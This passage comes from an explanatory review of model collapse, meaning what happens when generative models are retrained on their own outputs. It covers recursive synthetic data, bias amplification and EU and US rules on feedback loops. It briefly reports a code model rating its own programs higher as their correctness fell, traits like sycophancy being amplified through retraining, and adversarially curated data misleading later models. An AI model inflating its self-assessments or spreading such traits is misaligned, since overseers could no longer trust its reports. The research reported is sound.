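Marbles behave the same way. If you keep the original ten and add ten new ones each round, the average variety never falls by more than 6.3% in total. If you replace the marbles each round instead, it falls by 65% in ten rounds. But even when you keep the old marbles, the share of red has no tendency to return to 60% after an unlucky start. It settles at a random value, as patrol shares did in the urn model of policing. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove the equivalent for bell curves. If all the added data is synthetic, the average squared error of the mean stays between its initial level and twice that level.

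Turgeman and Tirer also cite *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), by Kazdan and colleagues, as evidence that error grows without limit when data is replaced but stays bounded when it accumulates. But *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), by Zhang and Chen, cites a 2025 paper by Barzilai and Shamir as showing that accumulation works only under certain regularity conditions, which are technical requirements on the kind of model. According to Turgeman and Tirer, that 2025 paper's guarantee for accumulation also covers only a limited number of rounds when each sample has a fixed size.

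Zhang and Chen study a case where more data may not help. Researchers who want to predict an outcome from thousands of genes often pick the most promising genes first and fit a model to those alone. If earlier models supplied the outcome labels, the ranking of the genes can shift until a relevant one drops off the list, and later fitting can't recover it. Accumulating data avoids this only if the relevant genes still rank high enough under the combined labels; otherwise, a larger sample reinforces the wrong ranking.

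Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with faces was less encouraging than their experiment with stories. Error still rose when new data was added to the old, although much more slowly than when it replaced the old. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared, even though every round of training included the original photographs.

### One name for several outcomes

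Whether those faces are an example of model collapse depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings in the literature: error that grows without limit, concentration on one or a few outputs, a drift toward uniformity, and the amplification of flaws that earlier models introduced. They use only the first when they claim that accumulation avoids collapse.

Alemohammad and colleagues call a process "MAD" if the average distance from the original distribution grows over the generations, whether or not it has a ceiling. By that standard, accumulating fails in the regression model, because the error rises every round even though it never passes 1.64. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which rare cases fade, from late collapse, in which the outputs bear little resemblance to the original and usually vary much less. For training with no new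 real data, the definitions give these results:

| What counts as collapse | Replacing | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | Yes | No, in the regression model |
| Distance from the original keeps growing | Yes | Yes, toward a ceiling |
| Rare cases fade | Yes | Yes, in the experiment with faces |
| One outcome remains | Yes | No, in the marble example |

Much of the apparent conflict between "inevitable" and "avoidable" comes from comparing different rows of the table. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) words this more carefully than most papers. It describes accumulation as mitigating the problem and uses "prevent" only for methods whose later models are no worse than the first.

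The choice of measurement causes similar trouble. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, track collapse in language models by checking whether the meanings of the models' sentences become less spread out, much as Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in Olmo 3. This helps detect repetitive text but could miss the opposite failure, such as a simulation by Khelifa and colleagues in which a diffusion model's outputs scattered more widely with each generation.

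Counting the members of a category can also miss losses within it. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator on pictures of clothing and accessories for six rounds, including some fresh pictures each time and adding random noise to some of the synthetic ones. At the end, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

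The same researchers found that developers may be able to predict such a loss without running the whole sequence. They trained many single-generation models on data with different numbers of rare examples, recorded how each responded, and chained the results together mathematically to estimate the risk of losing the core of the rare group over six rounds. For nine of the ten kinds of model tested on simple two-dimensional data, the estimates were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, the average error was 16.4 points, because its behavior changed between rounds in a way that single-generation tests couldn't reveal.

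### How much fresh data is enough

Even a little fresh data changes the long-run outcome. If the marbles are replaced each round but each draw has a 10% chance of coming from the original bag, the average variety settles at 63% of its original level instead of zero. With 1,000 marbles, it settles at 99.5%.

Turgeman and Tirer worked out exactly when fresh real data is enough to keep a bell curve accurate as it is repeatedly refitted to an accumulating pool of data. The samples aren't labeled as real or synthetic, so the model treats them all alike. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if the real share of each new batch, multiplied by that batch's share of the whole pool, sums to infinity over all rounds.

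Any fixed share of real data, even 1%, passes this test. If batches stay the same size, the share can even shrink toward zero, as long as it does so slowly enough. It can fall in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, which takes it to 14% by round 1,000 and 7% by round one million, but not in inverse proportion to the square root, which takes it to 3% and 0.1% at the same points.

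However, convergence can be far too slow to be useful. The table shows how much an already large pool must grow to halve the squared error of the mean.

| Synthetic share of each new batch | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times |
| 100% | The error never halves |

When less than half of the new data is synthetic, it makes the estimate worse by a roughly constant factor. Above 50%, that factor keeps growing. In a pool of one million samples built up from batches that are 90% synthetic, about 100,000 samples are real, but the estimate is only about as good as one from 100 independent real samples. Picking out the real samples would therefore increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold. This is a strong argument for labeling generated content, at least where it makes up most of the new data.

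In related work, Hardt examines when the first language model in a retraining loop stops influencing later ones. Suppose the first model gives a word too high a probability, and 10% of each later training set is fresh human text. If the rest comes only from the latest model, the excess shrinks by a tenth each round, and about a tenth of it is left after 22 rounds. If developers keep all the old data, the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to t^−0.1, where t is the number of rounds, so removing nine tenths of it would take on the order of ten billion rounds.

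This seems to reverse the usual advice to accumulate data, but Hardt assumes unlimited data in every round, which rules out random drift. With no fresh text, Hardt's model never changes. In practice, accumulating data reduces new sampling noise but preserves old errors, and discarding it does the opposite. Which is better depends on whether the first model's errors or the noise from later samples is the larger problem.

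*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) calculates how quickly old errors fade when each round of training mixes fresh data with the latest model's output. If a is the fresh share, an error made m rounds ago counts for (1 − a)^(2m) of its original size. After ten rounds, that is 12% with 10% fresh data and about one millionth with 50%. If every round added the same error, the total would level off at roughly 5.3 times a single round's error with 10% fresh data, 1.3 times with 50% and 1.01 times with 90%. The formula is approximate and assumes small errors. After 20 generations in the paper's simulation, outputs had clearly dispersed with 10% fresh data, had spread moderately with 50% and were stable with 90%.

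Turgeman and Tirer's reassuring result doesn't carry over to systematic errors. They model a bell curve fitted to data from another bell curve, so the only errors are due to chance. In Khelifa and colleagues' analysis of early stopping, a fixed share of fresh data limits the shift that stopping early causes but never removes it. Turgeman and Tirer's experiment with a diffusion model on small photographs may show the same problem. Image quality improved at first whenever some of the new data was real, but with a large synthetic share it eventually stopped improving. They suspect their simple training method was the cause, and they may be right, but a systematic error would look the same.

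Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible, which is true of a closed loop because nothing can restore a lost category. But in Hardt's loop and in the marble example with fresh draws, later data can bring back what earlier rounds lost, as long as the fresh data still contain the rare cases.

### How close the experiments are to practice

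Few of these setups resemble how companies train large models. The language models were tiny, the image experiments used as few as 128 examples per round, and most loops fed a single model its own unfiltered output. Gu and colleagues point out that synthetic text on the web comes from many models, and these can differ more than successive versions of one model do. Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models have kept improving dramatically while developers collect data from a web that contains generated text. This is strong evidence against predictions that models would soon become useless, but weaker evidence that they retain rare cases, because a model can improve on average while losing some of them.

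Synthetic data is not necessarily worse. The children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as their real data came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers also generate training data deliberately. Olmo 3's Think version, for example, learned from worked solutions written by two other models. A small model that learns from a better one can become more capable even as the range of its outputs narrows, which is different from a model training on its own outputs.

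Developers also filter synthetic data, which can change the outcome. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* cites studies in which an outside check on the synthetic examples prevented the decline. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) analyzes loops in which people, or programs that encode expert knowledge, correct the examples before training.

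*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) found that filtering a model's outputs before training on them was not enough. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned SantaCoder, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 of its own programs per round, and checked whether the results held in three other families of code models. Some training loops had no review. Others kept only programs that passed fixed checks, such as whether the code compiled, or only those that the model itself scored well.

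Every version solved fewer programming problems by the end than it had at the start. Fixed checks kept the code running and sometimes slowed the decline, but a program can compile and still give the wrong answer. Tests that check a program's answers would be a much stronger filter. Self-review sometimes seemed to help at first, then stopped working. In the clearest case, the model's scores for its own programs rose while their correctness fell. The loops included no new human code, so the experiment shows the limits of weak filters in a closed loop, not what happens in a typical company's training.

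Knowing how much web text is AI-written would help show how urgent the problem is, especially if we knew whether AI writes more than half of new data. Research on model collapse mostly assumes a share. Alemohammad and colleagues predicted that synthetic data would soon far outnumber real data online, but their evidence was a few examples of AI-generated pictures in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. The earlier counts of chatbot vocabulary in biomedical papers come closer to a measurement, but they cover only one kind of text. They also include papers that people wrote themselves and had a chatbot polish, so they don't estimate how much text machines wrote. Even an accurate figure for the whole web wouldn't give the share in a model's training data, because developers discard much of what they collect and add text from other sources.

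## When retraining makes a skew grow

A generator's variety and average skew can change independently, and the skew can grow without any visible loss of quality. Suppose one version draws men in 60% of its pictures of doctors, the next in 65% and the next in 70%. The pictures may be just as sharp and the faces just as varied. Research on model collapse mostly tracks quality and variety, so it can miss this increase. To detect it, researchers have to measure the skewed share, such as the share of men, toxic sentences or right-leaning articles, in the output of each successive model.

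### A ceiling on the total

Taori and Hashimoto analyze a loop in which people and a model both label new data. The first model learns only from human labels. In each later round, the developer keeps all the old data, adds m examples labeled by people and k labeled by the latest model, and retrains. The pictures or prompts always come from the same source, so only the labels can become skewed.

What happens next depends on a property called consistent calibration. A training method has it if its models' outputs show about the same skew, on average, as whatever data they learned from. It isn't enough to copy the original human labels faithfully, because the labels change from round to round. If training never adds more than δ of skew to that of its data, and δ doesn't grow with the dataset, total amplification relative to the human labels never exceeds

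δ × (m + k) / m

To derive the formula, suppose the training data are already e points more skewed than human labels. The next model's labels then have an excess of at most e + δ points, and fresh human labels have none, so the average excess in the new data is at most k/(m + k) × (e + δ). The data stop getting worse when this equals e, which happens at e = δ × k/m. A model trained on those data can add another δ, which gives the total above.

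The table applies this to δ = 2 points. The last column assumes that training adds the full two points every time and that the dataset grows in small steps.

| Model-labeled share of new data | Ceiling | Amplification when the dataset has grown tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (k = m) | 4 points | 3.4 points |
| 80% (k = 4m) | 10 points | 5.0 points |
| 90% (k = 9m) | 20 points | 5.7 points |
| 100% (m = 0) | none | 6.6 points |

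The skew may stay below the ceiling because training may add less than δ in most rounds. Even when training adds the full δ, the old data slow the skew's growth. When the model supplies 90% of the labels, the distance to the ceiling halves only after the dataset has grown about a thousandfold. The ceiling also doesn't limit random drift in any single run.

Good calibration keeps the skew each model adds small, but even small additions can accumulate indefinitely unless fresh human labels keep pulling the data back toward the original skew. Those labels can't help much, though, if every model adds 20 points.

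### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory in three settings. The first used a collection of small images, half of them dogs and the rest split among nine other classes. They started with 50,000 images and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share that the classifier labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models labeled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when models labeled half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second, because the models had more data. When each model could use only 50,000 images drawn at random from the growing pool, the skew grew more and came closer to the ceiling.

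The second test used imSitu, the collection of activity pictures in which an earlier model had exaggerated the share of women among cooks. In activities where 60% to 80% of the people were women, the average was 70%, but the first model's labels were 90% female. With δ at 20 points, the formula's limit is at least 110%, so it doesn't constrain the share. After 16 rounds, the share had reached 97% when models labeled 80% of the new pictures and 95% when they labeled half. In mostly male activities, the predicted share of women fell below 10%.

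Most of that amplification was there before any retraining. The first model added 20 points, and 16 rounds of feedback added five to seven more. Raising the human share of new labels from 20% to 50% changed the final result by only two points, so a developer would probably gain more by fixing the first model's calibration.

The third test retrained GPT-2, the small, early OpenAI language model whose completions were less toxic than its training data. Models wrote 80% of the new completions. One version of the test used nucleus sampling, which draws from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. The other used beam search, which is closer to argmax prediction.

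| Measure | Sampling: first model | Sampling: after 13 rounds | Beam search: first model | Beam search: after 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The researchers counted quotation marks because repetitive completions tended to contain many of them. With beam search, the count rose above the predicted limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, but the theorem requires a value that holds for every dataset the loop produces. A developer therefore can't get a guaranteed limit from a single test of the first model.

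They also tried a remedy based on the finding that networks which fit every training label can behave like samplers. They trained GPT-2 for five times as many passes through the data and kept using beam search. The final count fell from 5.7 quotation marks to 0.8. But perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, and a quarter of the model's five-token sequences appeared in its training data, compared with 2% for ordinary sampling. Sampling gave a lower count without these problems, so the experiment is more useful as support for the theory than as practical advice.

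### When someone chooses what to keep

In those experiments, every output the model produced for the loop became training data. In practice, people often choose which outputs to keep. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only enlarged pictures.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where such a loop leads. They give each output a score r for its appeal, as in preference training. If users choose among many candidates and each new model learns only from the chosen ones, then after t rounds

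odds of A against B = original odds × e^(t × (r(A) − r(B)))

This is the formula for the optimum of preference training with a penalty weight of 1/t. If the first model produces A and B equally often and users prefer A 55% of the time, A's share is 55% after one round, 88% after ten and 98% after 20. A's share grows more slowly with fewer candidates. With only two, it is 52.5% after one round, because half the time both candidates are the same kind and the choice changes nothing.

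Every model in this calculation copies its training data perfectly. The skew enters through the choice of data, not through training, so consistent calibration doesn't prevent it.

Retraining can make a skew grow even when the selection rule doesn't consider groups. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on pictures that a separate classifier could label with confidence, whatever they showed. The ten classes started out about equally common and became steadily more unequal, because the classifier's confidence depended partly on the class. When two thirds of each training set was real images, the shares stayed roughly equal, although average confidence still rose. The paper also proves a limit on how far such a mixture can move from the real data, but only when the generated share is below one divided by the number of candidates in each selection, or below 25% when there are four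 candidates.

Filters meant to prevent model collapse can have a similar effect. A hospital might keep only synthetic patient records that resemble those of its own patients, and so discard realistic records of people it rarely treats. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a bell curve and a filter that keeps the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance falls to zero even if the developer keeps all earlier data, including the original real data. Without the filter, accumulating 200 samples per round would preserve more than 99% of the variance.

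Diversity falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and patterns far from the target disappear. The proof assumes a loop with no new real data and a filter that favors a single point, which is harsher than many real filters. As a remedy, Qiao and colleagues let several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging their records. Filtering against this reference reduced the loss of diversity in their experiments.

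People's preferences may also change as they see more of a model's output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model this by moving simulated users' tastes toward whatever the generator produces. They prove that without outside data, an output with a large enough head start takes over completely. In their main experiment, the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, and the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats started to take over instead. When 90% of each training set was real images, split equally among the ten classes, the classes stayed close to equal with either starting preference.

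This experiment provides little evidence about changing tastes, because the simulated preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round. It mostly shows the effect of a strong, nearly fixed preference. The theory also doesn't explain why the 90% mixture succeeded. With the experiment's settings, the proof guarantees a single stable outcome only if the synthetic share is below about one in ten billion. The paper describes its constants as worst-case values, so the experiment is the better guide here.

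### Gender, politics and personality in language models

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) found that fairness and the representation of minority groups can decline when earlier models' outputs enter later training sets, even if the original dataset is unbiased. Later studies of particular skews in language models had more mixed results.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on about 28,000 short biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies and trained on those, for five rounds. In one version, the model continued the openings of real biographies, so nearly half of each text was still human-written. In another, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. Each round of training started from either the latest model or the same earlier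 model.

To measure bias, researchers asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The score below averages the squared differences between the model's success rates for men and women, so a higher score means a larger gap.

| How the model wrote | Each round started from | Before | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
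| Continued real openings | Latest model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| From three examples | Latest model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| Continued real openings | Same earlier model | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| From three examples | Same earlier model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.9 |

The gap widened in all four settings in the first round. After that, it clearly grew in two, barely changed in the third and shrank in the fourth. The model in the fourth setting was breaking down, so the smaller gap was not a useful improvement. The model's score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, dropped from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

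Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. In the first round, knowledge scores fell by less than two points while the gap grew by three to four, which supports this conclusion. The later rounds are noisier. In one setting the gap went from 17.4 to 14.2 and then to 18.3. In the setting with the largest final gap, scores on a separate stereotype test ended slightly lower, although another bias score doubled. The study used one model of half a billion parameters and gave no margins of error for its main results, so it is moderate evidence that training on synthetic text widens the gap and weak evidence that the gap keeps widening with further rounds.

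In *Bias Amplification* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own continuations of US political news, and its right-leaning skew grew over successive rounds. Their conclusions about remedies changed between versions. The first version reported that accumulating data reduced both the skew and model collapse. A summary of the same title from Holistic AI, where several of the researchers work, reports that accumulation, overfitting and a third remedy all failed to stop the skew, even when they controlled collapse. This suggests that preventing collapse isn't enough to stop the skew, but it remains uncertain whether accumulating data helps.

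The broadest test found little amplification. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and then trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs. ("Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further.) They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points out of 100 higher than in the first model with the trait.

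When models learned from generated documents, a trait grew in 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also rare when they learned from chat answers, and it depended on tiny details. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but faded to almost nothing with 26. It never grew in ten repeats of the 24-example run that used the same first model and different random seeds. Models that did amplify a trait often became incoherent, and one ended up answering mostly in emojis.

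The results were different for preference training, in which Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model. Traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the last, and the answers often stayed coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. This fits the mathematics of selection, in which the same preference has a larger effect each time a developer applies it to the latest model.

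These results are consistent with the smaller increases in the other studies. The five to seven points that feedback added on imSitu would fall below a 15-point threshold. The traits were also new to the models, while gender stereotypes and political leanings come from pretraining. According to Roe and colleagues, *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024) proves that repeated training amplifies biases in a model's prior, its tendencies before it sees the new data. A model that restarts from the same prior each time might therefore strengthen an old stereotype while losing an artificial trait. Nobody seems to have tested both in the same experiment.

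### Using selection to correct a skew

Selection can also reduce a skew, since the mathematics is the same whatever the selector favors. Suppose a generator draws women in 10% of its pictures of engineers, and users choosing between a picture of a woman and one of a man pick the woman 55% of the time. By the formula for many candidates, women reach 50% after 11 rounds and 88% after 21. Because a fixed preference can't hold a share at a target, someone has to remove the preference at the right time or choose the training examples to match the target directly.

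Wyllie and colleagues simulated the second approach by selecting training batches that represented each group, which improved fairness in their loops. Wei and colleagues instead chose which real images to add. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of a generator's output, although simulated users preferred airplanes. They assumed that real images of these four classes cost 25 to 30 times as much as the cheapest images.

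| Real images added each round | Real share of training data | Lowest share among the four classes | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of every class | 50% | 5.9% | 41,000 |
| Equal numbers of every class | 80% | 9.7% | 65,600 |
| Chosen to protect the four classes | 33% | 8.4% | 44,043 |

The targeted mixture and one equal mixture both met the goal, but the targeted mixture used less than half as much real data and cost about a third less. These results are from round 20 of a simulation in which preferences were known and a classifier could identify every class. A developer working with web data would not know what users are selecting for, and often would not know which group a picture or text belongs to.

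Selection also can't favor outputs that a model no longer produces. In the proof by Ferbach and colleagues, the loop ends at the highest-scoring outputs that the first model could generate. Some people may choose outputs to mislead the next model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated such attacks on an image generator and found that adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to defend against them.

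## What laws and proposed rules say about amplification

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems that learn from their own outputs. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers (the companies that develop a system) must reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations (feedback loops)" as far as they can, and take measures against any loops that remain.

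The rule covers only high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Social media feeds, chatbots and image generators are generally not high-risk unless someone builds them into a system that is, such as a hiring tool.

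Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure amplification. Providers must declare a system's accuracy and the metrics used, but they don't have to report whether a skew has grown, and the article sets no baseline or limit for that growth. The article's use of the word "biased" also leaves room for dispute. A bank's model can cause some of the defaults it predicts and still be perfectly calibrated, so a provider could argue that its outputs aren't biased.

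### Whether periodic retraining counts

A hiring tool that updates itself after every decision clearly continues to learn, but it is less clear whether the rule covers one that stays fixed for three months until its developer retrains it on the logged decisions. The Act's introductory recitals describe adaptive systems as changing while in use, which favors a narrow reading. A provider could then avoid the rule by releasing each retrained model as a new version, even though the feedback loop would be the same.

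The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to complying with the Act, takes the broader view. Its example of a feedback loop is a hiring system that its developer later retrains on the system's own outputs. Little legal commentary exists to settle the question. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that earlier research paid little attention to these provisions.

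Whether Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers systems that are only retrained periodically may matter less than it seems, because Article 10 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for harmful bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs. That duty isn't limited to systems that continue to learn. A provider who retrains every quarter on logged decisions would therefore have to check them for bias even if Article 15 doesn't apply, though Article 10 covers only the data and not the whole feedback loop.

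None of these duties apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the deadlines for high-risk systems now fall in 2027 and 2028. The amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which could help developers whose datasets don't record people's group membership.

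### Crime forecasts about places

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a particular person will commit a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that other crime forecasting remains legal. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* exclude place-based predictions from the ban, along with systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

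PredPol's maps rated grid squares of a city, so the ban would not have covered them. They may not be high-risk either, because the law enforcement entries in Annex III mostly describe tools that assess people, for example their risk of reoffending, or the reliability of evidence. If they are not high-risk, the rule on feedback loops would not apply to the kind of software researchers have studied most closely for those loops.

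Even when a police system is high-risk, its provider may not be able to detect a feedback loop. Providers must monitor their systems after release, partly to catch problems in those that continue to learn. But under the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data held by police. If that data includes patrol records, the provider can't tell which incidents officers discovered only because the software sent them there.

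### Draft standards on bias and data

Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into tests. If a provider follows an approved standard, regulators presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to cover every element of Article 15(4), with verifiable criteria where applicable. The deadline was August 31, 2025, but much of the work was unfinished a year later.

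Two drafts are especially relevant. The first, prEN 18283, is about managing bias. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes the draft's subject as bias that the provider or the user organization did not intend, judged by their own specifications. The draft covers both skew in the data and skew caused by the algorithm's design. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists a draft with a similar scope, dated November 2026.

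That wording makes the company's own specification a possible baseline, alongside the training data, the true rates and the world without the model. For example, the hiring program described earlier picked 85% men for a company whose staff were 70% men. If the company had specified that it wanted people like its current staff, it might call part of that skew intended. Discrimination law could still forbid the result, but a test based on the specification might not detect it. DIN's summary is a little broader because it describes unwanted bias as something the standard "includes", which leaves room for other kinds of bias.

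The second draft, prEN 18284, is about datasets and defines ways to measure qualities such as completeness and representativeness. A dataset can only be representative of a stated population, so a provider applying the standard has to choose a reference group. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* outlines a June 2025 version with separate sections on removing bias from data and from the labels people attach to them, both of which refer to the bias standard.

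Neither draft's published scope mentions feedback loops. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* page links the bias standard to the Act's rules on data, but the Commission assigned Article 15(4) to a standard on robustness. In February 2026, ETUC described a draft on accuracy and robustness. By July, a Luxembourg government list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), showed that draft's number next to a standard on transparency and included no robustness standard among the major European projects. The work may have moved elsewhere, but it isn't clear which standard will contain a test for feedback.

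Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, object that the Act leaves contested moral questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. They also warn that the standards could be too vague to help anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems they cover. The choice of baseline illustrates their first concern, because more careful measurement cannot tell engineers whether a hiring tool should match its training data, the pool of applicants or the working population.

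### Recommender systems under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 sets rules for social media feeds. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess at least once a year whether their services create systemic risks, for example to elections, fundamental rights or children. The assessment must consider the design of recommender systems and the "amplification" of illegal content, though the law doesn't define "amplification". The companies must then reduce the risks, which can mean testing and changing their algorithms. They must also pay for independent audits.

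A platform can meet these duties without calculating how much its ranking increased the reach of any content. The duties concern risk, so a harmful post that millions of people see can matter even if a newest-first feed would have shown it to just as many.

The same platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests or behavior. Researchers could compare this version with the personalized one, but it is a poor baseline. The law doesn't require it to be chronological, so one company could offer a newest-first list and another a list of the most popular posts. Users also choose which version they see, so a fair comparison would need random assignment, as in the experiments on Twitter and X.

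Courts have treated the option of a feed without profiling as a right for users. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make that feed easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram, and to stop switching users back to the default. EU DisinfoLab reports that class actions in Germany target the recommendation algorithms of TikTok and X.

The European Commission has also investigated ranking. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it. That December it fined X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data, but not for its recommender system. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of the recommender system to include X's planned switch to one based on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The next month it preliminarily found that TikTok's design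 was addictive, citing its personalized recommendations, endless scrolling and automatic play. That finding was about compulsive use and didn't depend on which posts or parties had gained reach.

### Three readings of one word

In the United States, several bills introduced in 2021 would have made platforms liable for content their algorithms promoted. They would have added exceptions to Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. All expired when that Congress ended in January 2023. The Algorithm Accountability Act, introduced in November 2025, would instead give platforms a duty of care to prevent foreseeable injuries from their recommendation algorithms.

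Stray and colleagues used the 2021 bills to argue that "amplification" is too ambiguous for law, especially law that affects speech. They found three common meanings. Suppose 900 people see a defamatory post in a ranked feed, none of them follow its author, and 1,000 would have seen it under a different algorithm. Whether the post was amplified depends on which meaning is used.

| Meaning of "amplified" | Was the post amplified? |
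|---|---|
| More people saw it than would have under a baseline algorithm | No, its reach fell by 10% |
| The algorithm showed it to people | Yes |
| People saw it without asking for it | Yes |

Comparison with a baseline is the most precise of the three, but a court would have to make many choices before it could measure amplification. It could compare the platform's current algorithm with an earlier version, a textbook algorithm or a chronological feed. A chronological feed on Facebook would require further decisions, such as whether to include posts from groups, and one that listed every new video on YouTube would be useless. Someone would then usually have to simulate how people would have behaved under the baseline, and decide whether to count views, clicks or shares. For a bill on health misinformation, they would also have to classify every post on the platform.

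Under the second meaning, amplification is just distribution. The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, one of the 2021 bills, referred to making information more prominent relative to other information. But a page has limited space, so showing any post makes it more prominent than those left out. A platform could therefore be liable for failing to hide something. Stray and colleagues think such liability comes close to banning the content itself, which could violate the right to free expression.

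The third meaning is about choice. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act would have kept the legal protection for search results and for rankings that users can easily understand, such as lists sorted by date, rating or number of views. But when someone searches for "politics", the search term doesn't show whether they want conspiracy theories about politicians, and people often use recommender systems to find things they didn't know to ask for. Easily understood rankings, such as lists sorted by views, can also create feedback loops.

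Stray and colleagues suggest that lawmakers name the specific problem they want to solve. Without defining amplification, a law could slow the sharing of any post that passes a certain number of views, give users more control over their feeds, or require platforms to explain why they showed something.

### Contested baselines in other areas of law

Courts already handle discrimination cases in which the baseline is disputed. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the US Supreme Court considered whether a district near St. Louis had discriminated against Black teachers, who made up 3.7% of the teachers it had hired over two years. Black teachers made up 15.4% of teachers in the surrounding labor market if the city of St. Louis was included, but only 5.7% if it was not, so the gap was either 11.7 or 2 percentage points. The Court sent the case back so that a lower court could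 decide, among other things, which comparison was right.

This is a good answer to the claim that a contested baseline makes a standard unusable. Legislators could also name the baseline in advance, for example by comparing a platform's new algorithm with the one it replaced. But the analogy is limited because both figures in *Hazelwood* described real teachers, whereas most platforms have no group of users who never had the algorithm. Employment law also gave the court a purpose to guide its choice, which was to find out whom the district could have hired. The 2021 bills had no comparable guide, so Stray and colleagues' criticism applies better to those drafts than to amplification laws in general.

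### Whose speech a recommendation is

Even a precise definition of amplification would leave a constitutional problem in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform's choices about which posts to include and how to arrange them can be its own speech, which the First Amendment protects. The Court left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

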